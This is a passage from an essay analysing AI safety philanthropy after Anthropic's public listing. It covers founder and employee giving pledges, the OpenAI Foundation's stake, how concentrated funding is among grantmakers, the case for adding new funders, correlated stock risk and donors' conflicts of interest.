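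The value of the pledge changes quickly. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later, which cut the pledge's value by about $13 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when, how much or to whom they will give, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

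About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a matching program. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that the employees' own shares were worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion when the price was $95. At the offer price, that comes to about $66 billion, or an average of $25 million for each of some 2,650 participants. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Even then, the money may not reach a charity soon, because some of it will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts later and which have no annual payout requirement.

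The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund of its own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. It mentions AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Outside safety groups may therefore get little from the fund.

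The other giant is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That looks out of date, because OpenAI was reportedly proposing a valuation of $1.25 trillion in October (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*). At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $325 billion.

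| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move | Plans for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Undecided |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each donor chooses |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Safety research stays mostly inside the company |
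| OpenAI Foundation | $325 billion | Already giving | Perhaps $250 million in 2026 |

Anthropic has so far promised much smaller sums in cash, mostly for other causes. It has committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on workers, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career people in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards, though that counts as policy spending rather than charity.

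Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion, but Stan notes that Berger's projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. These figures cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare. They are also based on what donors intend to give, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

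### A smaller share of a larger total

Coefficient's share of AI safety giving was already falling before Anthropic's listing. The table uses rough public estimates from August 2026 for eleven funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025, in millions | Expected in 2026, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 | $1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 |
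| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 | $100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | $30 |
| Six smaller funders | $29 | $50 |
| Total | $554 | $1,780 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

The 2026 column is much less reliable than the 2025 one. Longview's figure is based on the assumption that it will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion to all causes, and the estimate that a quarter of this will go to AI safety is a guess. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share would be 65%. Some money is also counted twice, because Lightcone Commons, one of the six smaller funders, passes on gifts from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Two of the other smaller funders have no forecast and are counted as zero.

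Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and would have 2.6 in 2026. Funding would be less concentrated, but still much more concentrated than if eleven funders gave equal amounts.

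Coefficient's spending would more than double even as its share fell, so a group that relied on it for most of its budget in 2025 may rely on it just as heavily in 2026. But if Coefficient withdrew, it would be much more plausible, though still difficult, for the other funders to make up the difference. On the 2026 estimates, they could keep the field's total unchanged by giving 2.3 times as much, compared with nearly four times in 2025.

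### How many grantmakers would it take?

Suppose the founders gave 5% of their $112 billion each year, about the rate American law requires of private foundations. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Placing that money would take 37 more grantmakers if each placed $30 million a year. Hazell estimated in March that the whole field had 30 to 60 grantmakers, so the profession would have to grow by more than half and might have to double.

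Nobody knows what share the founders will give to AI safety, or how fast. The table shows how many extra grantmakers the field would need under other assumptions.

| Share of the pledge given each year | 5% goes to AI safety | 20% goes to AI safety | 50% goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 37 | 93 |
| 20% | 37 | 149 | 373 |

Founders who expect transformative AI within a few years have a reason to give 20% a year or more, and that could require more grantmakers than the field could train in time. But $30 million may be too low an estimate of what each grantmaker can place in a year. Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team in late 2025, and the team made over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. At that rate, 24 people could place the $1.1 billion.

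### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient

Lewars asks donors whether they would prefer Coefficient to double in size by 2027 or a second funder of Coefficient's current size to appear. The total budget would be the same either way, so his preference for a second funder depends on how the money would be managed.

He compares Coefficient to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market, where sellers end up making whatever that buyer wants. He also doubts that one funder can be good at grants of every size. A $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one need different deadlines, checks and tolerance of risk. A funder that handles both may keep the small group waiting until it runs out of money.

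Lewars also argues that existing funders can't grow fast enough. In 2025 Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all its causes and GiveWell gave $418 million. He is skeptical that any large organization can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit the two to about $2.8 billion the next year. Even if they doubled every year, they would need almost five years to reach Ransohoff's $37 billion. The Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present spending. Lewars therefore expects that if donors all chose the same two organizations, much of their money would be left waiting to be spent.

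His limit is only a rule of thumb, and Coefficient's AI safety giving is on course to exceed it by growing two and a half times in a year. One program can grow faster than the organization around it, at least for a while. The limit alone also doesn't favor a second foundation. If every funder could at most double, two funders of half the size would have the same combined capacity as one. A new funder helps if it can grow faster from a small base, as Longview seems to be doing, or can hire people who would not have worked at Coefficient.

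Lewars concedes several objections, including that a new foundation may take its senior staff from existing funders. If 18 of the 37 new grantmakers in the example came from other funders that couldn't replace them, the field would gain only 19, who could give out about $570 million a year. For candidates outside the usual hiring pool, he suggests the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That is a strong reply for global health, but a new AI safety foundation would do better to recruit people with experience in computer security or government, who would need time to learn the field.

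He also expects a new foundation to make worse grants at first. Suppose its grants do 30% less good per dollar than Coefficient's for two years and then match them. Over ten years of steady spending, they would do 6% less good on average, a modest loss in exchange for an independent funder. Over three years, they would do 20% less. Someone with very short AI timelines could accept all of Lewars's reasoning and still prefer to give to an existing funder.

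Lewars's advice partly accounts for this. He thinks many donors should expand medium-sized funders from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, which avoids starting from nothing. He suggests that anyone giving more than $100 million consider helping to start a new funder, preferably with a few donors of similar size, but calls the decision marginal at that level. He thinks only the AI companies' founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board could create a true equal of Good Ventures. Lewars runs a fund himself, so he could benefit if donors took this advice.

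### The case for using the experts who are already there

A typical Anthropic donor gives too little to justify hiring a grantmaker. Someone who spreads the average $25 million over ten years gives $2.5 million a year, a twelfth of what one grantmaker could place. Twelve such donors could share a grantmaker, or they could ask an existing funder for advice. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Coefficient was already advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give.

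There is also some evidence that experienced funders can grow without lowering their standards. Hazell reported that as Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in size over a year, its grants grew almost in proportion, while their impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, there were plenty of good projects left to fund. But he worked at Coefficient, and nobody outside it seems to have checked his claim. Grants of $140 million are also weak evidence about what would happen at $2 billion, since a team funds the most obvious opportunities first.

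If thousands of donors followed one adviser, a few people would decide where the money went. Coefficient Giving's leaders don't seem to want this. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role." In September, it invited proposals for Launchpad Funds, new or growing funds that could each eventually handle at least $100 million from other donors. It expects to make at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three larger ones of $10 million or more.

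The program covers global health and wellbeing, but the idea would suit AI safety too. An experienced funder could share its records and training with new funds while leaving them to make their own decisions. Coefficient would still have picked all of the new funds, so a donor who thinks it has a serious blind spot would want at least one fund whose founders Coefficient had turned down.

### Many donors with the same shares

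Funding from new donors is also less secure than it looks if they all own the same kind of asset. *AI stocks could crash* raised this problem when much less money was at stake. It added that a crash would probably coincide with falls in other investments, so donors' capital might halve.

In the crash that Chen asked about, the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value. A fall that large from the offer price would reduce the founders' pledge to $22 billion. On the assumptions above, the pledge would then provide $224 million a year for AI safety, enough for about seven grantmakers, instead of $1.1 billion. That is still a lot of money by the field's past standards. The crash would mainly harm groups that had hired staff and signed leases based on the higher price.

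A second or third funder with Anthropic shares offers little protection against this, just as adding funders who share the same blind spots corrects few errors. A donor whose money came from another industry would help more, though perhaps not much more in a severe crash. One of Chen's respondents had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy.

If AI advances quickly, these donors' AI shares will probably rise just when safety work becomes most urgent. Some donors hold AI shares for this reason, a strategy known as mission hedging. It makes sense for money that a donor plans to spend only if AI moves fast, but it is a poor way to fund a five-year contract with a research group, because the group's salaries don't fall with the share price. Donors could sell enough shares to cover their firm commitments and keep the rest, but most Anthropic employees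 can't do so before the spring.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

A donor's wealth can also influence which projects seem worth funding. Critics of the AI companies fear that most Anthropic money will go to technical research, which the companies welcome, and very little to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. Researchers who want those grants might avoid criticizing the companies, and weak safety work could reassure politicians while development continued.

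The worry applies even to donors who aren't greedy. At the offer price, each founder's pledged shares are worth about $16 billion. Suppose a campaign for a pause would halve Anthropic's value if it succeeded. A founder who wanted nothing for themselves would still have $8 billion less to give away, and would lose another $2 billion on the shares they planned to keep. They might support the pause anyway if they thought it would prevent a catastrophe. But they would have to be more certain of this than a donor with no AI shares, and people are good at finding reasons to doubt a conclusion when acting on it would cost them money.

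One reply is that technical research may well be among the best things to fund, and a donor's interest in it doesn't make it less useful. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action also shows that AI money can support some regulation, though safeguards a company can accept are very different from a halt. Employees will make thousands of separate decisions, and some may give to groups their employer dislikes. Individuals can also support lobbying that a private foundation such as Good Ventures mostly can't.

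The existing funders have the same problem to some degree. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. But the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic does well, so giving everything through Coefficient would not make the field independent of the AI companies.

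Selling the shares would reduce a donor's conflict of interest, because a pause in AI development costs their charity far less once they have exchanged Anthropic stock for a broad mix of investments. Until then, a donor could let people who own no AI shares make the decisions about advocacy and outside scrutiny of AI companies, and promise the money in advance so that it can't be withdrawn after an unwelcome report. The OpenAI Foundation's conflict is harder to resolve because it appoints the board of the company that provides its wealth. Any research it funds on the dangers of OpenAI's models is therefore partly a study of its own decisions.

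### More money and the five premises

Large donations weaken the speed premise most. An expert funder with spare staff can grant an extra $10 million quickly, but once its staff are fully occupied, any further money has to wait. 80,000 Hours expects that much of the new money might take years to spend for this reason. A second funder then speeds up grantmaking in the field, even if it is somewhat slower than the first, provided it doesn't take the first one's staff.

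Large new donations strengthen only part of the judgment premise. Good grantmakers become more valuable because each has more money to direct, but the case for keeping them all at one funder gets weaker. A big funder can learn from its record which grantmakers to trust, but this advantage levels off. A second funder with $400 million a year and an average grant of $2 million would make 200 grants a year. In the earlier example, that was enough to tell a better grantmaker from a weaker one, as long as the funder could recognize the successes.

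Large new donations affect project creation in a similar way. A field with more money than good projects has an even greater need for people to start new ones. In 2025, only Coefficient could credibly offer a new organization $20 million to expand. But if Longview does give $350 million in 2026, it could make the same offer, and so could any Anthropic founder who hired a small team.

Coordination is harder when new money comes from many smaller donors than when it comes from a few large ones. Three large foundations form only three pairs that need to compare plans, and fifteen form 105. The 2,650 Anthropic employees in the matching program would form 3.5 million pairs, so they can't coordinate by talking to one another. They need shared advisers or a platform that splits costs among donors. This part of the case for concentration therefore gets stronger as the number of small and medium-sized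 donors grows.

Large new donations also strengthen the argument from quality control. In the earlier example, dividing a fixed budget among five funders did little harm, mostly because each had so little to spend that the number of bad grants barely rose. New donations remove that limit. A harmful project that four funders have refused can now find a fifth with money left over, who may be a newcomer and not know why the others refused. Anthropic's employees could keep their separate accounts and still agree to have one reviewer check their riskiest grants before making them.
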